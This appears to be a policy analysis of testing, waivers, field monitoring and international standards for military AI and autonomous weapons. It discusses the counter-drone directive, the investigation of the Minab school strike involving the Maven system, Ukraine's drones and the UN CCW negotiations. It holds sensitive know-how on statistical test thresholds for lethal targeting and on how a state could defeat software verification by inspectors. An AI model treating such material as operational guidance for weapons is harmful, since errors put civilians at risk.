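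Officials must also use relevant approvals and test results from elsewhere. A counter-drone task force will keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safety measures (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). According to ExecutiveGov, non-weapon equipment, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the correction removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to help coordinate legal support and fielding reviews. The services will now send finished legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. A footnote describes only this removal, so the 10-day target probably still stands.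 The new route is a little awkward because the task force exists to get counter-drone weapons into use quickly. It does no harm if the adviser simply forwards the files, but it would matter if the adviser began asking reviewers to reconsider.

In the corrected copy, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. This is a fair response to the harm delay causes. But the September version required a signed explanation for every refusal, which takes effort and attracts attention. Unless approvals require an equally full explanation of the risk of acting, busy officials will find it easier to approve than to refuse.

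### Duplicate paperwork and missing evidence

Much of the memorandum is sensible. If the Army has tested a jammer and the Air Force buys the same jammer for the same job, a second safety review may only copy the findings of the first. A good way to judge any cut is to ask whether people would know less about the weapon's behaviour afterwards. They would if the only trial near civilian aircraft were dropped, but not if the cut were a second form repeating the same test results, even if both cuts saved the same number of days.

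Cases are difficult when two uses look the same on paper but carry different risks. Suppose an automatic interceptor wrongly fires at one in every 100,000 friendly or civilian aircraft that pass. A remote base that sees 20 such aircraft a day can expect a wrong shot about once in 14 years. A base beside a busy airport that sees 1,000 a day can expect between three and four a year, even though the system, configuration and official purpose are the same. An official at the airport base should therefore treat the traffic as a material change that creates a new risk and ask for further evidence, but can still reuse the earlier bench tests, warhead data and software checks.

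For learned software, "the same configuration" also has to mean the same trained version of the model, running on the same hardware, because two batteries with identical part numbers may carry models from different months.

Ten days can be enough for a legal review if the lawyer receives complete test results at the start. The ten days begin only once the lawyer has the necessary information, so people will dispute what is necessary. A programme office in a hurry may say that a summary is enough. The lawyers could avoid that argument by publishing a standard list of what they need, including error rates for each condition in the operating envelope, failed trials and the exact software version. The list would also speed up the work, because testers would know from the start what to record.

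Hegseth's memorandum allows interim or conditional approvals when testing points to a low or manageable risk. This rightly postpones some of the paperwork while still requiring evidence from testing. An interim approval would be dangerous if officials granted it because no problems had been found in a weapon that had barely been tested.

### When a waiver is defensible

Sometimes a unit needs a weapon before the evidence is complete. A waiver can then be the right decision, provided it names the person responsible for the risk, states which evidence is missing, limits the weapon's use, and has an expiry date.

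Suppose soldiers at two bases face drone attacks every night. The army has a new interceptor and wants evidence that it ignores an abort command less than 1% of the time, which takes 299 trials without a failure. The army has run 60 trials, all successful. In a defensible waiver, it would state that the evidence supports a failure rate below about 5%, but not below 1%. A named general would accept that risk in writing. The interceptor would go only to the two bases, where crews expect to give about 20 abort commands in the next two months. Even at a failure rate of 5%, it would ignore about one of them. If the army sent the interceptor everywhere and crews gave 400 abort commands, it would ignore about 20 at the same rate.

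The waiver's expiry date depends on how long the remaining trials will take. At ten a day, the remaining 239 take 24 days, so a 60-day waiver leaves room for bad weather and broken equipment. The waiver should also end early if the interceptor fails a trial, unless the general reviews the new result and decides to continue it. Unless the 239 trials are scheduled at a range, the expiry date would mean very little, because the army would have learned nothing more by the time it arrived.

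Stating which tests are missing is the easiest condition to meet and the one officials are most likely to skip. A general who signs for "residual risk" hasn't accepted any specific risk. A programme office that can't name the missing tests doesn't understand the weapon well enough to ask for an exception. The missing tests should also determine the limits on use. If nobody has tested the interceptor near helicopters, the base should keep helicopters away while the weapon is switched on.

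Current rules only partly meet these conditions. Under Directive 3000.09 a senior official must grant the waiver, and the notice to Congress includes the waiver's expected duration, but the rules don't clearly require either the waiver or the notice to list missing evidence or set limits on use. The counter-drone memorandum provides for time-limited approvals and assigns an owner to every barrier. But that owner's job is to remove the barrier, so someone else should be responsible for the risk of removing it.

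The June memorandum sets stricter terms for exceptions in its passage on ending contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its AI policy. The White House lets an agency make an exception for up to a year, and the agency's head must personally report it in writing within 30 days. The Pentagon could apply the same terms to a weapon that has not finished its trials.

An expiry date also carries a risk. If the 60 days run out during a week of heavy attacks, the soldiers may lose the interceptor when they need it most, and no commander will want to switch it off. The general should therefore decide on a renewal two weeks before the end, using the latest trial results. A second renewal should need a more senior signature than the first, because the army will by then have had four months to finish work that should take one.

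## Testing after fielding, and testing faster without skipping steps

Once soldiers have the launcher drone, every mission could show whether it still works as well as it did in the trials. But the army learns little from a mission unless the drone records what happened and someone later checks whether it was right.

### What has to continue in service

The drone's log should include each picture it flagged, the time and place, the label and confidence score, the model version, and what the operator saw and decided. Without the version number, engineers can't tell whether a run of errors began with an update. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its log, so it should transmit a short record before impact. Jamming can block that transmission, so the army may have the fewest records from the hardest missions.

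If the drones flag 2,400 vehicles a week, analysts won't have time to recheck them all, but they could pick 120 at random and compare each with later satellite pictures or strike footage. At ten minutes each, that takes 20 hours a week, about half of one person's job. The sample has to be random, because operators report only the errors they notice. Analysts should also look for missed launchers in some of the pictures where the drones flagged nothing.

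Engineers should run regression tests on every software change before any unit receives the new version. Testers should add every failure from the field to the permanent test set, so that they notice if a later version reintroduces it. As with earlier tests, they should withhold part of that set from the developers.

The army also needs to be able to return to the previous version, which engineers call a rollback. Units should practise this, because crews may have forgotten the old software's weaknesses, and it may not work with a new camera. A rollback helps only if the update caused the problem. If the enemy has new camouflage nets, the old version will probably do no better.

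Approvals should expire too. Richard and colleagues argue that fielding an agent becomes "a continuing act", because evidence about it can go out of date even when nobody has declared a change. They say that when testers can't produce the evidence, someone should take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty and the approval should lapse under stated conditions. This makes sense for the drone, whose approval might last six months but end sooner if the army moves to a new region or fits a new sensor. A date alone is a crude limit, since a week of snow may change more than six quiet months.

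### Twelve errors in 120 checks

Suppose the army approved a targeting system on the understanding that 5% of its identifications would be wrong. This week's random sample of 120 identifications contains 12 errors, or 10%, while analysts would expect six at the approved rate.

If the true rate is still 5% and the errors are independent, the chance of finding 12 or more is

*P*(12 or more) = Σ C(120, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 12 to 120,

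where C(120, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 120. The sum is about 0.017, so bad luck alone would produce a week like this about once in 58 weeks. The system has probably become worse, but the sample doesn't show by how much. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%.

A unit that repeats this check every week will sometimes have bad luck, so it has to choose in advance how many errors should set off an alarm:

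| Errors in 120 that set off the alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a week, if the rate is still 5% | Chance of noticing in a week that the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 7.9% | 77% |
| 12 or more | 1.7% | 54% |
| 14 or more | 0.3% | 31% |

Even at the middle setting, a healthy system has a 60% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a quick, larger check rather than scrapping the system.

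On the day of the alarm, the unit should tell its operators, require a second source for each identification and preserve the logs. Analysts should then check another 400 randomly chosen cases, which ten people can do in a day. They would expect 20 errors if the error rate is still 5%, and 40 if it has doubled to 10%. If the unit treats 30 or more errors as confirmation that the rate has risen, it will give a false alarm about 2% of the time when the rate is unchanged and miss a doubled rate about 4% of the time.

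The unit should also look at where the errors occurred. Suppose nine of the 12 came from the 30 pictures taken over snow, and only three from the other 90. Such an uneven split would very rarely occur by chance, even if analysts had compared 20 conditions. The unit could then stop using the system over snow while engineers retrain the model, and keep using it elsewhere. If the errors had instead begun on the day of an update, the obvious response would be to roll back the update.

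A commander in heavy fighting may still want a system with a 10% error rate, and that can be reasonable if operators catch most of the errors. But the official who approved the system at 5% should decide whether to accept the higher rate, rather than leave it to whoever is on shift.

### The rule on retesting

Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the military service responsible for a weapon must collect data after its first operational tests and test any further changes to make sure they haven't degraded critical safety features. Testers must use the Pentagon's best methods and automate them whenever feasible.

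The directive also requires tests to identify any new "operating state", a status the weapon can be in, such as searching, attacking or flying home. Each new or revised state needs its own tests. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. Suppose an update lets the launcher drone go from "radio link lost" straight to "attack", when it used to fly home. Both states existed before, and the update may change only a few lines of code, but it makes the weapon much more dangerous.

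The services must also watch for changes in the surroundings that call for more testing, so a move from desert to snow can require new tests even if the software is the same. The directive leaves others to decide how often to check and what level of error should trigger a check. Much of the data collection and retesting happens "as directed by" the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Hegseth cut by about half. The rule is sound, but how well it works depends on whether that office has enough people to give the directions. Like the rest of the directive, the rule applies only to weapons, so it doesn't require a headquarters to retest a targeting tool.

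### Investigating an incident

After a serious mistake, investigators need to reconstruct what the machine received, what it displayed and what people did next. They should freeze the software version and copy the logs before anyone installs an update. They can then replay the same inputs to see whether the error recurs, and change one input at a time to find its cause. They also need records from outside the software, such as how old the intelligence was, who reviewed it and how long they spent.

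On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school's land had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Human Rights Watch cites a New York Times report that US officers had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. In August, Kane and Chaudhry concluded that the evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error.

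More detail came out in September, when officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation spoke anonymously to Bloomberg News. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) carries the fullest version of Bloomberg's report. Satellite pictures showed walls separating the school from the base by about 2017, and a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The old entry went into the Maven Smart System, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

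According to the officials, Maven did in several minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken staff hours. Some staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and it might not have caught the error.

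This account partly changes the earlier conclusion. None of the officials is reported to have said that a model misidentified the school as a barracks. The failure they describe lay between the database, the software and the staff, because people at each stage could assume that the check had happened at another. A test of Maven's accuracy on pictures would not have found this failure. Testers could have found it by planting 20 obsolete entries in an exercise list of 1,000 targets and counting how many were caught.

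Palantir disputes that its software was at fault and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data. After the strike, it added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders can't judge how well it works without knowing how many it missed, but the idea is good. Random sampling can measure an error rate, but it is a poor way to find a rare but disastrous error. If five of 1,000 sites had changed their use, a random check of 100 sites would have only a 41% chance of including any of the five. Software can compare the date of every entry with newer pictures and pass all the doubtful entries to a person.

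A United Nations fact-finding mission went further than the Pentagon's investigators. In a non-binding report in September, it said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

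The Pentagon's own findings remain unpublished. In March, Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead the inquiry and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). An outside general is a better choice than one from Central Command, but Central Command both carried out the strike and ordered the investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence.

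Officials said in September that the main report had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it at least until after the elections, while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was continuing. As of early December 2026, the full report does not appear to be public. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but this would do little to speed up the investigation if the Pentagon never declared it complete.

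Most of the public account therefore comes from unnamed officials, and several newspapers repeat the same Bloomberg reporting without confirming it independently. The delay may also leave staff at other headquarters that use Maven with the same mistaken expectations, which a short technical warning could correct without settling who was to blame.

### Saving time while keeping the evidence

Much of a testing schedule is spent waiting for a test range, for data, or for a redesign after a problem is found late. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the government's auditors at GAO, compares Pentagon policy with the methods of leading companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers early, test repeatedly as the design develops, and keep asking users what they think. They also use digital twins (virtual models of a product) and digital threads (linked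 records of its design, tests and use).

The auditors found some of these methods in the Pentagon's rules for software and urgent purchases. The methods were largely missing from the rules for major weapons and for rapid prototyping, which account for most weapons spending, and from the planning documents of the programmes the auditors examined. The auditors did not measure how many months each method would save, so the study is stronger evidence that the rules lack these methods than that adding them would save much time.

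GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which would have required Navy testers to make agreements with users for continuing feedback. The Navy plans instead to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to their test planning groups. All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026. The Air Force expected to finish its changes by the end of 2026 and the Army and Navy by the end of 2027. The Pentagon wants new AI models within 30 days of release, but it did not expect to finish revising its purchasing policies to make testing faster until January 2028.

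CNAS makes compatible proposals in *Safe and Effective*. It wants operators to work beside developers from early in a programme, when changes are easy to make. Suppose an operator notices in the third month that the drone's warning box covers the abort button. An engineer can move the box in an afternoon. If nobody noticed until the final trials, the fix could require new software, new training and another trial. But operators who join early soon become experts, so the final trials still need ordinary crews who have never seen the drone.

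CNAS also wants the Pentagon to give testers and contractors validated simulation tools to share, so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. Sharing saves the most money on models that every programme needs, such as those of weather or enemy jammers. But a mistake in a shared model affects every programme that uses it, so shared tools need more checking than tools built for a single programme.

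Another proposal would require contractors to disclose which parts of a system use AI that raises new testing problems. Testers would then be less likely to miss "hidden AI", such as a learned component inside a sensor that they thought followed fixed rules. CNAS also suggests adapting the safety rules for tests, because a crash with no crew on board puts different lives at risk. That could save many weeks of preparation, but people are often still nearby, such as the captain whose support boat capsized in the Navy's 2025 trials.

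Automation saves the most time on tests that engineers repeat. If a computer can run 10,000 recorded scenes overnight, engineers can test every new version and spend their working hours on the failures. A team can also reuse old results for anything a change couldn't have affected. A new drone battery might require new tests of range and cold-weather performance, but not another legal study of the warhead. The team should write down why each old result still applies, because a heavier battery might make the drone turn more slowly.

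To save time on security paperwork, Kane and Chaudhry propose giving rapidly updated models provisional security approval by default and monitoring them continuously. They would keep a separate test of whether the model does its job. A reviewer could then clear a model for the network in weeks, but it would not be used in a targeting cell until its accuracy had been measured against that of human analysts. This division is sensible, but the monitoring must be good enough to detect an intruder, and the Pentagon lacks the staff for the performance testing.

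### Fielding in stages

An army can also shorten the wait by giving a tested system to a few trained units first. Suppose the launcher drone has completed 299 trials of a particular test without wrongly flagging an ordinary vehicle, which supports a failure rate below 1%. The army gives it to two units, which use it for the same kind of task 600 times in a month. If analysts check every case and find no failure, those uses alone support a rate below about 0.5%. In ten units, 3,000 uses without a failure would support a rate below 0.1%.

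Now suppose the trials were lucky and the true failure rate is 1%. The first two units would see about six failures, and almost certainly at least one. If the army had sent the drone to 100 units at once, they would have used it 30,000 times in the same month and had about 300 failures. Starting with two units limits the harm and still provides evidence that would have taken months to gather on a range.

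Fielding a system in stages works only if someone detects its failures, which is harder in a war than on a test range, where testers know where they parked the vehicles. The first units to receive the system also tend to be enthusiastic and well trained, so their results may make it look better than it is. The army should therefore include an average unit in the second stage. It should also set the conditions for expansion before the first stage begins, because otherwise a video of one success at the front may influence the decision more than the error rate does.

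Staged fielding also has an ethical limit, because soldiers in the first units can receive training and a warning about the drone's weaknesses, but nearby civilians get neither. It is a poor substitute for trials, though a good way to gather more evidence about a system that has passed them.

### What Ukraine shows about learning in combat

Ukraine offers the strongest case for learning by use. Drone crews there often speak directly to the makers, many of them small firms, and send them video from recent flights. An engineer may hear about a new jammer within days and supply an update soon after. The government has also run a scheme in which units earn points by uploading video of confirmed hits and spend the points on equipment in an online market, so makers quickly learn which products crews want.

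Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. If that is right, crews who once needed five to ten drones for each success would need one or two. The figures seem to be estimates from people close to the programmes rather than results of a controlled trial. Crews may use the better drones on easier targets, and a successful hit doesn't show that the crew chose the right target. The gain is probably real, because software that steers without a radio link solves a clear problem, but its size is uncertain.

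The records are also biased toward success. A scheme that rewards confirmed hits collects plenty of video of them, while a drone that loses its link and crashes in a field may leave no record. Makers would learn more if crews also received credit for reporting failures.

Some of Ukraine's advantages in testing depend on having cheap small drones and using enormous numbers of them. To tell whether an update has raised the hit rate from 40% to 50%, a unit needs roughly 400 flights with each version. A unit that flies 100 drones a day can do this in eight days. A navy that fires 40 cruise missiles a year would need 20 years, so it has to learn mainly from simulation and trials.

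A defined front also makes identification easier. If 90% of the vehicles in view belong to the enemy, and software finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others, more than 99% of its flags are correct. When targets made up 2% of traffic, only 27% of the same software's flags were correct. An American force hunting launchers among civilian lorries would be much closer to the 2% case.

Finally, Ukraine is fighting for its survival, so a crude weapon today can be better than a reliable one next spring. That reasoning is weaker for a country that can choose whether and when to start a distant war. Other militaries can still copy Ukraine's quick contact between crews and makers and its frequent small changes in exercises, provided that each update passes its regression tests before it reaches a lethal weapon.

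### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon wants to build this sort of adaptation into a new organisation. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. According to National Law Review, the project is to develop a purchasing process that links operators, developers and manufacturers, and that emphasises rapid testing and fielding.

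According to the law journal, the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems is likely to handle developmental testing. A joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate draft would create a similar command with its own budget and authority over operational tests. As of early December, Congress had not settled the matter.

Putting testing beside training and deployment lets the people who find a fault warn crews the same day. But the task force would then judge drones it also wants to deploy, so its operational tests would not be independent.

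The schedule adds to the pressure. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November that calls for an initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Its reported milestones cover guidance to the forces, career fields for robotics, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander by 7 January, but not a test plan. The memo is only one page long, so a plan may exist elsewhere, but none appears to be public.

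The Army has ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and breaching systems by fiscal year 2028, which starts on the same day as the command's deadline. Some of these machines are large, expensive and likely to operate close to friendly soldiers, so Ukraine's experience with small drones is a poor guide to how much testing they need. If the task force runs the operational tests for these machines, an official outside it should approve each test plan and receive the raw results.

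## Testing standards shared between states

An independent official can make one army finish its trials but has no power over a rival's. In the race model, each side neglects safety partly because the others do, so a shared promise to test and train properly might relieve some of the pressure to neglect it. Governments have already written several such promises, though most are vague about the tests.

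### What governments have promised so far

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and nearly 60 states have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, and in 2024 they called for an alliance-wide system of testing. At the United Nations, diplomats have negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Their working draft is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS).

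| | Political Declaration, 2023 | NATO principles, 2021 | UN draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Rigorous tests within stated uses, over the system's whole life | Tests within stated uses, over the system's whole life, using NATO or national certification | Tests that include realistic simulations |
| Training | Users, and officials who approve use, understand the system's limits | Not among the six principles | Commanders and operators understand the system's limits |
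| After changes | Checks that systems which keep learning have not lost critical safety features | No stated trigger for new tests | Legal review if a change significantly affects targeting |

None of the three is legally binding, and none requires testers from outside the programme or sets a maximum failure rate. A government could claim to comply after its contractor flew 20 easy missions. In the UN draft, states "must" have ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war, but only "should" test their weapons beforehand. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 is stricter than any of them, so the United States would give up very little by accepting commitments at this level.

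JSP 936, which the UK Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, is closer to a working rule. It covers AI from planning to retirement, and each defence organisation has to name a senior officer responsible for it. Ministry staff have to follow it, but it gives other countries no rights, and the UK can change it alone. Project teams also judge for themselves how much testing is proportionate. That suits a ministry with hundreds of different systems, but it makes JSP 936 hard to use as an international standard.

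Support for joint statements has fallen at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles that included robust testing and operator training, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

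### How the UN talks lost two words

The testing language in the UN draft changed several times in 2026. Some participants at a January consultation complained that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The wording was back by July, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wanted to keep it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a draft that called for tests in realistic and variable conditions and for targeting functions that are "adequately predictable and reliable".

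These words matter because they require the weapon to be reliable. A duty only to test it could be met even if the weapon did badly in its tests, as with the Pentagon's checklist for fielding. "Adequately" is still vague, but a critic could at least ask a government what failure rate it considered adequate.

Delegates also argued about simulation. Australia wanted the word "realistic" put back before "simulations", according to a United Nations transcript. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, had cautioned against relying on "realistic simulations" at all. Australia's change would be an improvement, though no draft seems to have required anyone to check a simulator against real flights.

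On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the group's Dutch chair circulated a compromise. Some states had objected that certain terms had no agreed meaning in the law of war, so he added explanations of them, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Armenia welcomed the new draft's safeguards on reliability, but the final report, which the group adopted by consensus the next day, did not include them.

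Delegates discussed the removal of reliability, predictability and traceability a week later, in a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil regretted the removal and said all three had been in every earlier version. In fact, the December draft lacked them too. Cuba made the same complaint, and Austria blamed last-minute demands by a few delegations, which it did not name. France listed legal reviews of modified weapons and the technical details of testing among the matters still to settle. The United States also wanted more work on when and how states should review modifications.

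The group did make progress on which weapons future rules would cover. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on the last day that the group's description depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its designers intended. The launcher drone would therefore count as autonomous if it could attack by itself when jammed, even if no unit ever used that mode. The chair also distinguished, in nearly the same way as the Pentagon, between a group of targets that people have selected and a category from which the weapon chooses.

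### What the November conference decided

Most states wanted to go further. During the group's March session, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By November, about 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

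Despite its objections, Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text created no new legal duties, should never become the basis for a binding treaty, and did not require anyone to share source code or training data. The last condition would severely limit any future inspection.

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva for a week and ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general, however, had wanted a finished treaty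 by the end of 2026, and the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

A binding duty to test autonomous weapons is therefore at least two years away, and any one of the 128 parties can block it. Supporters could write a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, as states did for landmines in 1997. Singapore warned in September that a treaty without the states that build these weapons would hardly be effective. This objection is strong for testing because, while a ban may shame countries that haven't signed it, it is difficult to see how a testing standard could shame a country that keeps its test results secret.

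### What China and Russia say

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said that human control helps ensure that forces obey the law of war, but that each state should decide what form this control takes. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. That may be true of accurate weapons, which is a reason to measure accuracy, but Russia proposed no way to do so.

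China's position is less clear. It told the same meeting that it supports the continuous development of rules, and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. But in a 2022 paper for the talks, it defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. For example, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started and able to teach itself to exceed human expectations. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) criticises a definition of this kind because it leaves out most weapons that armies already use or soon will.

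Chinese specialists writing for one another sound more worried. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare for a 2024 study. He found defence experts who doubted that China's armed forces had good enough data and testing, and questioned whether commanders could trust the systems. These concerns suggest that some Chinese experts care about testing, but they are also evidence that the testing is poor. The articles don't show what the Chinese military does today, and there seems to be no public record of its trials comparable to the American one.

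### What an inspector can see

Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can count or measure. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nothing similar exists for AI. Researchers who study what happens inside a model can't yet produce evidence that other experts would all accept.

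Suppose two states agree to field only tested software, and one secretly loads an untested version onto 100 of its 1,000 drones. If inspectors could read the software on 50 drones chosen at random, they would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of the 100. Sampling enough drones is therefore easy, but inspectors would find it hard to trust what they read.

Inspectors could check whether a drone carries the same software that went through the trials by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes that change whenever anyone alters a file. But a state could build the drone to store the approved fingerprint and report that one. Even a genuine match would show only that the state had tested this version, not that the tests were hard or the results good. A crew could also load different software after the inspectors left.

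A state also has good reason to hide the evidence that inspectors most need. If an enemy learned from a test report how badly the drone that looks for launchers performs at night, it would move its launchers at night. Missile counts are sensitive too, but an enemy can't use them to work out how to defeat the missile.

### Steps that need little checking

Some agreements could help even without inspectors. Fujimoto and Benz point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than limits. The four measures below differ a good deal in what they would achieve.

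A government can publish its procedures for reviewing weapons, including who must approve a weapon and what evidence they need to see, without revealing the weapon's weaknesses. The United States and Britain already do this. Other states could copy the rules or point out gaps in them. However, publishing the rules doesn't show how well officials apply them.

**Exchanging test methods.** At the September meeting, the United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states carry out their legal duties, and India wanted to share best practices. Allies have the most to gain. Suppose three of them buy the same drone, and each runs 100 independent trials of the abort command without a failure. Each can claim on its own that the failure rate is below about 3%. If all three used the same method on the same software version, under conditions relevant to each of them, they can pool their 300 trials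 and claim a rate below 1%, which saves each about 200 trials. This is the most promising of the four steps because it makes testing quicker and doesn't require anyone to accept delay. NATO would be a natural place to start.

Rival states would share much less than allies, but even they could exchange methods for measuring automation bias or checking a simulator. A state can explain how to find faults without revealing the faults in any particular weapon.

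**Incident notification.** In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to avoid dangerous encounters at sea, and on regular meetings to discuss any that happened. They needed no inspectors, because each side could see what the other's ships did. A similar agreement could cover a drone that strays over a border. The state that owns the drone would quickly tell the other side that the flight was unintended and whether it had stopped other flights. The message could be a lie, and a full explanation is unlikely, since the Pentagon has not published even its own report on the school strike in Minab. But a short message might still prevent a retaliation that neither side wants.

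In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither can check the other's command system, but each probably wants this limit for itself anyway. The ICRC proposes two limits that would restrict armies more: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule that the rest may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example of an object this rule would exclude is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The second limit would also make testing easier, because a tank is always a military object, while the bus looks the same whether or not it is carrying soldiers. But negotiators removed this restriction from an earlier UN draft, so its prospects are poor.

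### If a rival signs and cheats

Sceptics can reasonably object that an honest state would spend months on trials while a rival signed the same document, skipped the trials without anyone being able to prove it, and fielded its weapon first.

The usual reply to the worry about cheating is that testing mostly helps the state that does it. Its weapons arrive later, but they work better and its own soldiers are safer. A state that breaks a promise to test gets a drone sooner, but the drone may fail the first time someone jams it. A promise to scrap missiles is different, because a state that keeps it has fewer missiles than one that cheats.

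This reply is right only up to a point, as the earlier example of the untested weapon shows. Testing there was worth a delay of up to 5.3 months. But suppose half of the harm from a failure would fall on foreign civilians, and the government ignores that half. It then counts only half of the benefit of testing and stops after about 2.7 months. It would test for that long without a treaty, but has no selfish reason to continue. A shared standard could therefore add something after that point, which is also when a signatory would be most tempted to cheat.

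A state can reduce its exposure by promising only the testing it would be willing to do alone. Such a promise would still be useful if officials on both sides test less than their own interest requires because they overestimate how fast the other is moving. A government needs another reason to keep a promise of additional months of testing that mainly protect other people, such as a domestic law or allies who refuse to operate beside weapons whose test results they haven't seen.
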